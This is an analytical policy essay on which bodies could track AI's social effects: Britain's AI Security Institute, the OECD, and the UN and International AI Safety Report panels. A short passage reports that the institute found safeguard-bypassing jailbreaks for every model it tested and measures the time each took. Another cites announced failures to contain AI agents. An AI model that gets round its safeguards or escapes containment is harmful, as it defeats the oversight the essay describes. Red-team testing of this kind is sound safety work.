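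Supporters of official statistics can fairly argue that the problems at the Office for National Statistics (ONS) became public. The ONS withdrew its weak figures and labelled the replacements, and an outsider then published a critical account of its management. A company could stop publishing an embarrassing chart without having to explain why.

Devereux concluded that the office's enthusiasm for new data and for being influential had drawn attention away from the duller work of maintaining core economic statistics. A monitor of AI could create the same problem, because it would be new, prominent and attractive to ambitious staff. If an agency neglected its labour force survey to run the monitor, it could end up reporting every fortnight how many firms used AI while losing the evidence of what had happened to their workers.

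## The case for AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. A statistical agency would have noticed either model only months later, as part of a rise in the share of firms that report using AI.

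That head start is the main argument for making an AI safety institute the custodian. Its staff can work out what a new model does, developers already give it access, and it can keep dangerous results secret. It should also be better at choosing which technologies to ask about than the Census Bureau, which had trouble with self-checkout lanes.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and more than 100 technical staff according to the ministry's latest annual report (DSIT, 2026). Its future department is uncertain. By October 2026, when the AI minister gave the speech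 *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the government also had a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, though the institute's website still named DSIT at the end of November.

The UK government set aside £240 million for the institute over the Spending Review period, according to its *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. That is about £60 million a year if spread over four years. The autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, a trade association for technology companies that had asked for more money for the institute.

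DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting skilled engineers to government on lower salaries than companies pay.

Some of the tests already work as indicators. When the institute tries to break a model's safeguards, it records how long an expert needs to find a method that works across many harmful requests. The expert needed ten minutes to extract forbidden answers about biology from one leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute has found such a method for every system it has tested, so the time required measures how much harder the attacks have become.

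A public body, like a company, can evidently lose control of a test, so the claim that these institutes are secure places to study dangerous systems needs a qualification. In a notice of an event in August 2026, the Institute for Law & AI lists the British institute with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among organisations that had just announced serious failures to contain AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The notice gives no details of the British case (LawAI, 2026).

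### The Frontier AI Trends Report

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute mostly shared its results with governments and AI companies, as it acknowledges in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Most of the report concerns what models can do in areas such as hacking, biology and autonomous work, but one chapter covers effects on society.

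For that chapter, the institute surveyed 2,028 people, chosen to match the British census, about using AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. It found that 33 percent had done so in the past year, 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. In the report's summary, the 33 percent becomes "over a third". The survey gives the public an independent measure of emotional use, which would otherwise have to come from developers. But the sample included only about 80 daily users, too few to show reliably which groups rely on chatbots most.

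The researchers also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions. The forum averaged about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage of the service the volume rose to more than 30 times that, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. People who post there are probably among the most attached users, so the result shows that some people become dependent, but not how many.

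The institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32 percent of chatbot users, or about 13 percent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a related experiment, people who researched political issues with AI gained almost exactly as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet themselves. An institute whose budget depended on alarming findings would have had a reason to omit that result.

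For finance, the chapter's third subject, the researchers classified more than 1,000 public software connections that let AI models use financial tools, by how much each let a model do unsupervised. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connections let models carry out transactions as well as read data. A survey question about whether a firm "uses AI" would not detect this change. However, the listings only show what developers offered, and nobody checked how much money moved through the tools.

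Each of the two surveys has been run only once so far. The institute says it aims to publish regular editions, and a second round with the same questions would turn the surveys into indicators.

### The persuasion experiments

The institute's most thorough work on a social effect is a set of four experiments with the University of Oxford, first released as a preprint in June 2026. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds more effectively than skilled humans. They registered their plans in advance and ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

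In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired each participant at random with a human persuader or an AI model, and the researchers did not tell them which. Each pair exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes, and the participant then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

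The researchers sought strong human opponents. They held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. The professional canvassers earned £140 an hour and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers among the selected groups could win up to £1,000.

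| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last debater row uses only AI results from the same experiment. In that comparison, the lead before coaching was 6.0 points, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

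The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and the number of accurate claims predicted success less well. Participants were poor at noticing which persuaders had made things up. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

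In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per participant compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated the policy proposals, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The AI still had a slightly larger effect on attitudes than humans did, but the fade matters when using these results to estimate effects on an election. A single conversation in June would probably have little effect by November, but one in the last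 week of a campaign might have much more. Nobody yet knows the effect of repeated conversations.

The participants were paid volunteers who talked with strangers by text and stayed to the end, which most people who receive a campaign message won't do. The experiments therefore measure how persuasive AI can be. A monitor would also need to know how often campaigns, charities and fraudsters use it. The institute's voter survey gives a rough idea of exposure to chatbots, but most of those voters were looking for information, not talking to a model instructed to persuade them.

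Five of the eight authors belong to the institute, which also funded the work. The researchers published the data and code but only 24 conversations, because institute policy forbids sharing transcripts with outsiders. The transcripts often contain personal information, and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. These risks are a sound reason for a public body to hold such data, but withholding the transcripts also prevents outsiders from checking how the researchers counted the claims.

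### Changes of name and remit

The British body was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name and a focus on national security and crime. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This removed some of the most familiar social questions about AI from its focus, including bias, which Gender Shades had studied.

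The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains that "safety" covers harm in general, while "security" usually implies an attacker. A strict reading of the institute's new name would exclude emotional dependence on a chatbot, which involves no attacker, but the institute did not read it that way. Its May 2025 research agenda included social disruption and the manipulation of opinion, as techUK (2025) noted, and it published its findings on emotional dependence ten months after the name change. The renaming has so far restricted its work less than critics might have expected, though a future minister could enforce the narrower meaning.

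The American institute has changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security tests, the assessment of foreign models, and voluntary agreements with industry. He also told it to oppose foreign regulation he considered burdensome to American companies. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and puts its budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's.

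Other American agencies have taken on parts of the testing. An interviewee in AEI's *Can cybersecurity policy keep up with AI* explains that the National Security Agency must decide which models fall under the government's voluntary framework. Executive Order 14409 also provides for classified benchmarking, and a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a larger role in setting public criteria. The public cannot use classified test results as indicators, though the results may help to protect the country. In *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, MacCarthy (2025) urged Congress to authorise the American institute permanently, which would at least make it harder for one administration to remake it.

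The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which alone enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. Developers must report serious incidents, and the Commission's guidelines extend this duty to serious cybersecurity breaches. The Office can therefore obtain records that the British institute has to request. However, those records are of little use for tracking gradual effects such as slower hiring or growing loneliness, and developers may be less frank with a body that can punish them.

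The institutes cooperate through a network, which launched in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By February 2026 its members were calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and adds "measurement", but the members still mainly measure models. In July 2025, for example, they published a joint exercise testing whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyberattacks. Since they could agree on a common test for models, they could probably agree on a common survey about chatbot use, which would allow comparisons between countries that a single institute can't make.

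### Jobs, ministers and companies

The largest gap in the British institute's work on social effects is employment. The institute deliberately studies effects closely tied to what models can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". DSIT has more than 100 AI specialists, but it takes its figure for how many businesses use AI from the Office for National Statistics. The 2026 Budget gave another £23 million to a separate AI Economics Institute.

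Supporters can reply that this is a sensible division of labour. Engineers who are good at finding flaws in a model have no particular skill in estimating unemployment, and recruiting labour economists to duplicate the statistical office's work would waste money. This argument is persuasive, but it means that a safety institute could not be responsible for all the indicators. It would be best suited to monitoring effects that depend closely on a model's abilities, such as persuasion, fraud and emotional reliance.

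Ministerial control is a harder problem, because a minister can change the institute's remit by announcement, as Kyle did. In 2025 the law firm Osborne Clarke reported in *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* that the institute would receive its £240 million as it separated from the ministry, but in late 2026 the institute's website still listed it as part of the ministry.

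On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute believed, though it was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him. The institute released the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the same day. The warning supported his plan to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20. There is no sign that he influenced what the letter said, but the public learned of the advice because he wanted it known. A prime minister who had promised voters that AI was under control might have kept it private.

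The episode also shows the advantage of being inside government, since the prime minister cited the institute's judgment to MPs. A university team with the same evidence might have waited months to meet a junior minister.

The institute also needs to stay on good terms with developers because it has no legal power to require access to their models. In September 2026, it lost early access to new American models for 17 days after the White House intervened. A parliamentary committee has since called for statutory access and a separate regulator, with the institute supplying technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

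This kind of dependence could make an institute reluctant to embarrass a company. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't label models or developers, so a parent can learn that some chatbots have much weaker safeguards than others but not which ones. The institute says it wanted to show general trends, which is a fair reason for a chart of progress but a less convincing one for a warning about safeguards. However, its persuasion paper identifies the models it tested from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and gives separate estimates for them.

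The institute's social research would also suffer less than its other work if developers withdrew access. Its researchers surveyed the public, read an open forum, examined public software listings, and ran experiments with commercial models, none of which appears to have required a developer to share a model early. If every company ended its agreement, the institute would lose much of its security testing but could still ask 2,000 people whether they had turned to a chatbot for comfort. For the same reason, a university with enough money and engineers could do much of this social research too.

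### A role beyond testing before release

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November 2026 that the institute should rely less on early access to models and help build a British industry of firms that check AI products for buyers. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and it could become the common standard. The institute could also help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service could then certify firms that meet them.

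They also propose that the institute and the government's agency for high-risk research do deeper research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think Britain could act as an honest broker in this work because the institute belongs to neither AI superpower. They warn against spreading the institute's technical staff too thinly, and the assurance role would require ministers to widen its mandate.

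The proposal would give the institute useful work that no foreign government could interrupt by telling developers to withhold a model. But certified testing firms would not show whether more people had lost money to AI fraud, and tracing agents would help only if someone counted and published what the agents did. The assurance role could also make the institute less neutral, because it would promote the firms whose methods it might later have to criticise.

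The institute could also repeat the social studies it has already designed, which would be cheaper. It could ask the same questions about emotional support every year, on a sample several times larger, and run the persuasion experiment on each new generation of models alongside the old ones for comparison. Neither would need a new law or a developer's permission, and the staff who built the first versions already work there.

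## The case for the OECD

Britain's AI Security Institute could ask the same questions about chatbots every year, but the answers would describe only Britain. Comparing countries requires persuading dozens of governments to count the same thing, which the OECD has done for decades with subjects such as foreign aid. OECD (2026) reported in April that aid from its main group of donor countries had fallen by 23.1 percent in real terms in a single year, the largest annual drop on record. It could make that comparison because donors had long counted their aid under shared rules.

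The OECD, founded in 1961, has 38 mostly high-income member countries and a permanent staff in Paris. Its supporters argue that making AI figures comparable across countries takes the same patient work as making aid figures comparable. Governments already use its vocabulary. The OECD agreed on a definition of an AI system in 2019 and later revised it, and the European Union's AI Act defines the term in nearly the same words.

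### From a definition to a table

Delegates from member governments first agree on what to count. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Few managers could answer a survey question in those words, so statisticians write simpler model questions, which national statistical offices adapt to their own surveys. The offices collect the answers and send the OECD the results by industry and firm size. OECD staff check the figures, query odd ones, put all the data in a common format and note any remaining differences beside the table.

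OECD staff can correct for only some differences between national surveys. If one country surveys all employers and another only those with ten or more workers, the staff can leave the smallest firms out of the first country's results. But Canada asks about AI use over twelve months and the United States about the last two weeks, and the staff can't calculate a two-week figure from the Canadian answers. Statistics Canada would have to change its question, which the OECD can request but not require.

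Aid is also easier to count than AI use, because governments record grants in their accounts, while few firms record how often their staff use chatbots.

### The Observatory, the capability indicators and the Index

The OECD publishes much of its AI work through its AI Policy Observatory, a website that combines national policies, data from partner institutions and tools for checking AI products. Some of this work doesn't meet the standard of the aid figures. On its *AI Incidents* page, the OECD warns that the Observatory's sources and methods may differ from those of OECD research, but argues that timely trends are useful while methods are still developing.

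For example, the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page lists a June 2026 analysis of chatbot use across countries and demographic groups. It used web traffic data from Similarweb, so the analysts did not have to wait for national surveys. But the data cover only visits to chatbot websites, not AI use inside office software, and the OECD depends on a private company to supply them.

In June 2025 the OECD introduced its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, social interaction and physical manipulation. Each scale has five levels, and the top level represents full human ability. The first ratings, based on evidence up to late 2024, put AI at level two or three on every scale. A government can compare the ratings with the abilities an occupation requires and decide which jobs to watch. However, experts must review the evidence for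 each new rating, and ratings based on 2024 evidence are of little help in judging 2026 models.

The OECD.AI Index followed in February 2026. According to OECD (2026), it combines existing indicators with new ones to measure national AI capabilities and governments' progress in carrying out the OECD's recommendation on AI. It could show that a country has written a strategy and built computing centres, but not whether its citizens are better or worse off as a result.

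### How a news story becomes an incident

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) comes closest to counting harm. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

Suppose a hospital's software wrongly sends patients home and forty news outlets report it. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups the reports into one event. A small OpenAI model reads the event's summary and discards the event if it seems irrelevant. Otherwise, a larger model labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models also label the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. If most of the forty articles focus on what might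 happen next, AIM will record a hazard even though patients were harmed.

Another OpenAI model then uses three articles from prominent outlets to fill in details such as the type of harm, the severity and the country. It also compares the event with the ten most similar entries to avoid counting it twice. AIM adds new articles to an event for four days. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so coverage of a lawsuit against the hospital a month later could add a second incident for the same harm.

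AIM analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. It classes "around 10" of them as incidents or hazards according to one part of the OECD's description, and an average of 30 according to another, which is a large discrepancy for a monitor whose main product is a count. The OECD says it does not independently verify the news reports AIM uses, and that they cover only a subset of all incidents.

That subset is not random, because a robotaxi that hits a pedestrian makes the news, while software that rejects good loan applicants may not. Newspapers also emphasise different AI risks depending on their country and politics. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which documents an earlier version of the method, describes the daily articles as English-language. If so, AIM would have missed many harms reported only in Korean or Portuguese.

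More coverage of AI also produces more counted incidents. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a conference presentation on AIM, reports that the number of incidents has risen while their share of all AI-related news events has stayed stable, so the rise may reflect growing interest in AI, growing use of it, or both. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* avoids this problem by sorting reports into 14 themes and comparing each theme's share of coverage. But a surge of stories about deepfakes would shrink the share for privacy even if privacy incidents were increasing.

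In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tested whether AIM could inform policy on work. AIM had tagged 600 American incidents between January 2023 and August 2024 as affecting workers. These tended to concentrate in arts and entertainment, which Ledford linked to disputes over copyright and personal likeness and to the heavily reported Hollywood strikes. The only available label was "workers", which covered both people whose jobs AI was changing and the engineers who built it. Ledford concluded that neither AIM nor a second incident database was detailed and reliable enough to guide policy on protecting workers.

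Ledford downloaded the data before November 2024, when the OECD replaced its older classifier with OpenAI's models. In tests of the old classifier, 89 percent of the sentences it flagged as incidents were incidents. But the test set contained 245 incidents and only 94 other sentences, whereas incidents are rare in real news, so the test is a poor guide to how many false entries the data contained. The old system identified the type of harm correctly only 57 percent of the time. The OECD's description of the new method does not include comparable figures.

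The change of method created a break in the series, and the OECD is repairing it properly by reclassifying the older incidents with the new method. It may have to do so again whenever OpenAI withdraws one of the models. Awkwardly, the OECD also relies on OpenAI's models to determine which news stories count as harm from AI, including stories about OpenAI. Nobody has shown that this biases the count, but the OECD could check by having people, or another company's model, classify a sample.

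### The Hiroshima reports

The Group of Seven (G7) large democracies began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. They then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations followed it. The OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. Its original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on topics such as how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content.

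By the end of November 2026, the OECD had listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 published since the start of October 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had reported in both rounds. The list also includes a Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP, but not Meta or xAI. When the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in May, more than 50 organisations pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). Six months later, more than half of those organisations, including Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI, had no new report on the list.

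*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports and found them hard to compare. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Many questions asked only whether an organisation did something, which Bogen and colleagues think encouraged vague answers.

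According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff verify only that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from the list for giving false information, but because it does not routinely check the answers' accuracy, it would probably have to learn about false information from someone else.

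Researchers who interviewed 11 of the first participants presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. Several people there objected strongly, arguing that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward those that wrote for a good score. The researchers accepted the objection in *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, and proposed that submitting a report should earn a company credit for choosing to be open. That may be a sensible way to recruit companies, but it gives outsiders no way to tell which developers are careful.

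Version 2.0 has more structured questions and separates model developers from companies that build applications or use AI. Answers should be easier to compare within each group, though harder to compare with those from 2025. Even perfect answers would describe how companies manage risk, not what happens to the public. A monitor could improve the framework by adding a few numerical questions, such as how many serious incidents a company recorded in the past year.

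### Dues, grants and consensus

All members pay into the OECD's main budget, which was €229.9 million in 2024. They share part of the cost equally and the rest according to the size of their economies. The OECD's *Member countries budget contributions* puts the American share for 2023 at 18.3 percent, followed by Japan's at 8.5 percent, while Iceland paid 0.6 percent. Members paid another €122.1 million in 2024 for programmes that interested only some of them. These sums cover everything from tax to education, so work on AI has to compete for funding.

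Assessed dues let the OECD keep permanent staff without applying for a new grant every year. But the organization accepts voluntary contributions for particular projects, and a new monitor would probably need them. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supported the development of AIM. If such a donor lost interest, the OECD would have to find the money elsewhere or scale back the project.

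The OECD's founding convention requires members to decide by mutual agreement, although a country can abstain without blocking the others. Members' delegates also sit on the committees that plan the work, and many reports on AI need a committee's approval before publication. Members are therefore slow to agree on new definitions, but one government cannot easily overturn them. President Trump could order the Census Bureau to write "Super Intelligence" in its survey, but he could not change the OECD's definition of AI without the agreement of other members. The United States could also block an update that everyone else wanted. The need for consensus also makes uncontroversial subjects more likely to be chosen. Members can easily agree to compare how many firms use AI, but some would probably resist a comparison of how often police misuse facial recognition.

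Critics worry that a country paying nearly a fifth of the OECD's main budget can pressure its staff. The aid figures are some evidence against this. The OECD published them even though they showed a 56.9 percent fall in American aid, as IISD's *ODA in historic decline* reports, and put Germany ahead of the United States as the largest donor for the first time. However, people expect the aid figures each spring, and suppressing them would cause a scandal. A large contributor could more easily stop a new AI indicator at the planning stage, when few people outside the committee would know about it.

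### Companies, members and non-members

The OECD can't compel a developer to hand over usage records or explain an incident. Its supporters reply that its members can pass laws, and that the OECD could design a common form for the reports those laws require, so that a company doesn't need a different format for each country. A common form would be useful, but governments would have to pass the laws first.

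The OECD also depends on its members for most of its statistics. When Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended its main employment estimates in 2023, the OECD had no British labour survey of its own to use instead. It can't publish data faster than its members collect it, so any shared table would set annual European figures beside fortnightly American ones. As a custodian, it could preserve and compare national indicators, but it couldn't keep one going after a member had stopped paying for it.

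Neither China nor India belongs to the OECD, which leaves out more than a third of the world's population and some of the leading AI developers. The OECD has partly filled the gap through partnerships. It has combined its members' AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, which includes India, in what it calls an integrated partnership. The Indian company Infosys has filed Hiroshima reports in both rounds, and a "Friends Group" of 57 countries supports the Hiroshima process. Non-members also take part in OECD measurement when they see a benefit. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* notes that an OECD index of digital government covers eight countries applying for membership, including Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand.

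China would be the hardest country for the OECD to cover. The Hiroshima framework accepts organisations only from OECD members, members of the Global Partnership or countries that have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China is in none of these groups. A similar gap has lasted in the OECD's aid statistics. The 2025 figures include twelve governments outside the donor committee, among them the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, but still not China or India.

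## The case for international scientific panels

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes scientists from China and India, which do not belong to the OECD, as well as from Russia, Iran, Cabo Verde and the United States. Its members review other people's research and report their overall conclusions to governments. The International AI Safety Report does the same for a narrower subject.

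One reason for international scientific panels is that few governments can judge AI research for themselves. The United Nations panel concluded that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A labour minister in a small country may see one study in which young Americans are losing ground to AI and a Danish study in which almost nobody is. She may have no adviser who can explain the difference. If scientists from many countries agree on an explanation, all governments receive it at the same time, and the minister will find it harder to quote only the study that suits her. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the UN panel would let all member states take part on an equal footing, "regardless of their technological capacity" (Euronews, 2026).

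### What synthesis can settle

A panel's members answer a question by collecting the relevant studies, judging the quality of each one, and arguing about the wording of an answer until most of them can accept it. In July 2026, for example, the UN panel found that current research does not allow a clear conclusion about how AI will affect the labour market. This finding is useful to a legislator who has heard from one lobbyist that mass unemployment is certain and from another that it is a myth.

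The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, so it could not survey employers to settle a question that published studies leave open.

The figures on emotional use of chatbots show the same limit. The panel reports that at least 24 percent of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. The AI Security Institute's British survey put emotional use at 33 percent, but the two figures cover different things, so they don't show that the British are more attached to chatbots. A panel can point this out, but only a body that runs surveys can ask people in both countries the same question.

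In its July report, the UN panel also listed subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. A monitor could use that list as a work plan. It includes whether the time people save on single tasks makes the economy more productive, whether existing rules for AI have any effect, and AI's use of energy and water, which has no standard measure across the whole life of a product. On social cohesion and civic life, the panel says researchers have only "snapshots", without "the cumulative trajectory". To show that trajectory, somebody has to measure the same indicators every year.

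A panel can therefore do only part of a custodian's job. It can check and interpret figures and tell governments which ones are missing, but it does not collect or preserve them. It also has no special access to developers' records. If a company publishes only flattering figures from its usage logs, the panel can warn readers that the figures are selective but cannot require the company to share the rest.

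### How the Safety Report works

At the Bletchley Park summit, governments backed a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Britain then commissioned the Safety Report and appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as chair. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. They also published two short updates in October and November 2025, because a yearly report goes out of date quickly in this field.

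The writers control the contents. More than 30 governments and international organisations, including the European Union, the OECD and the UN, nominate advisers who read the drafts. These advisers may give only technical feedback, such as pointing out a misread study, and the chair and the writers decide what to do with it. An adviser therefore can't remove a paragraph that embarrasses her government.

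Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, supply the Safety Report's secretariat. This is convenient because the British institute's staff understand how researchers test models and Mila's staff know the chair. But the report's writers also assess evidence from the British institute while some of its staff organise their work. Nobody has shown that this changed a finding. Still, much of the criticism of the UN panel concerns who runs its secretariat, and the Safety Report's is at least as close to one government.

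The Safety Report's future is less secure than its reputation suggests, because it depends on a commission from one government. No treaty or UN resolution obliges Britain to pay for a third edition or another country to host it. A minister looking for savings could argue that the UN panel now covers much of the same ground with the same scientist in charge. The best reply is probably that a narrower subject allows more depth, and that hostile governments would find it harder to stop a report that needs no vote in the General Assembly.

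### How the UN panel came about

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN then opened applications to anyone with expertise in AI. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in about five weeks. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them, considering expertise, region and gender, and recommended them to the Assembly. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two members from any country.

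In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by a vote of 117 to 2, according to the UN. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. The United States had let the resolution on the panel pass the previous August, but Newsday reports that it now objected strongly. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said it regretted that anyone had called for a vote. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on the panel despite their government's opposition.

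American opposition matters more for the panel's access to evidence than for its standing, given the size of the majority. Companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the panel would find it easier to get better data from the American companies if the US government asked on its behalf.

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. They then held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published their report on 1 July. A week later, governments met in Geneva for the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution had created. The UN had expected the panel's first annual report by then, but the panel called its report preliminary, which seems fair for three months' work.

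The report shows signs of the hurry. Its main text covers seven broad domains, from cybersecurity to child safety, in under 40 pages, and the chapter on economic implications takes up about a page. The list of 386 references includes the Safety Report and several other works twice. In the disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably a mistake for "unanimous". These flaws don't make the findings wrong, but a reader who wants to know how AI is affecting employment will learn more from the studies the panel cites.

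The panel also wrote its own description of AI, which begins with machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and adds that modern ones learn from experience in the form of data. A critic writing in Tech Policy Press objected that treating data as "experience" makes software sound like a person and leaves out the companies that build it. The panel's next sentence, about systems that infer outputs from inputs, is close to the OECD's definition, so two governments using the two texts would probably count much the same products. The objection is stronger when someone has to decide what to measure, because a person who thinks of AI as something that "acts" will measure what it did and may forget to ask who decided to sell it to schools.

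The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish a fuller, annual report in time for the Global Dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. The panel will have had about ten months to prepare it and has said it will consult outside scientists more widely.

### Two panels, one chair

| | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
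| Who created it | British government, after the 2023 summit | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who give technical feedback | Appoint the 40 members |
| Who controls the text | Chair and writers | The members |
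| Output | Full editions in 2025 and 2026, with short updates | Annual reports and thematic briefs |
| Secretariat | AI Security Institute and Mila | A UN digital office, with staff from other UN bodies |
| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and Ressa |

The UN panel's subject is closer to what a monitor of social effects would cover. Its members have to consider AI's benefits for farming and health as well as its possible harm to elections, and they include specialists on children's rights and African languages whom a report on advanced AI might never consult. But the panel has to leave out military uses, and it has decided that this also excludes chemical and biological misuse of AI in military matters. A security monitor would need to find figures on these subjects elsewhere, if anyone publishes them.

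The UN panel also has the broader claim to speak for the world. A supporter writing in Tech Policy Press contrasted it with a recent G7 summit at which heads of state met technology executives while everyone else looked on. But the panel has more governments to satisfy than Bengio's writers on the Safety Report do. When the Assembly appointed the members, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, China urged them to treat building countries' capacities as a core issue, Iran wanted developing countries to have more of a voice, and Britain stressed scientific rigour.

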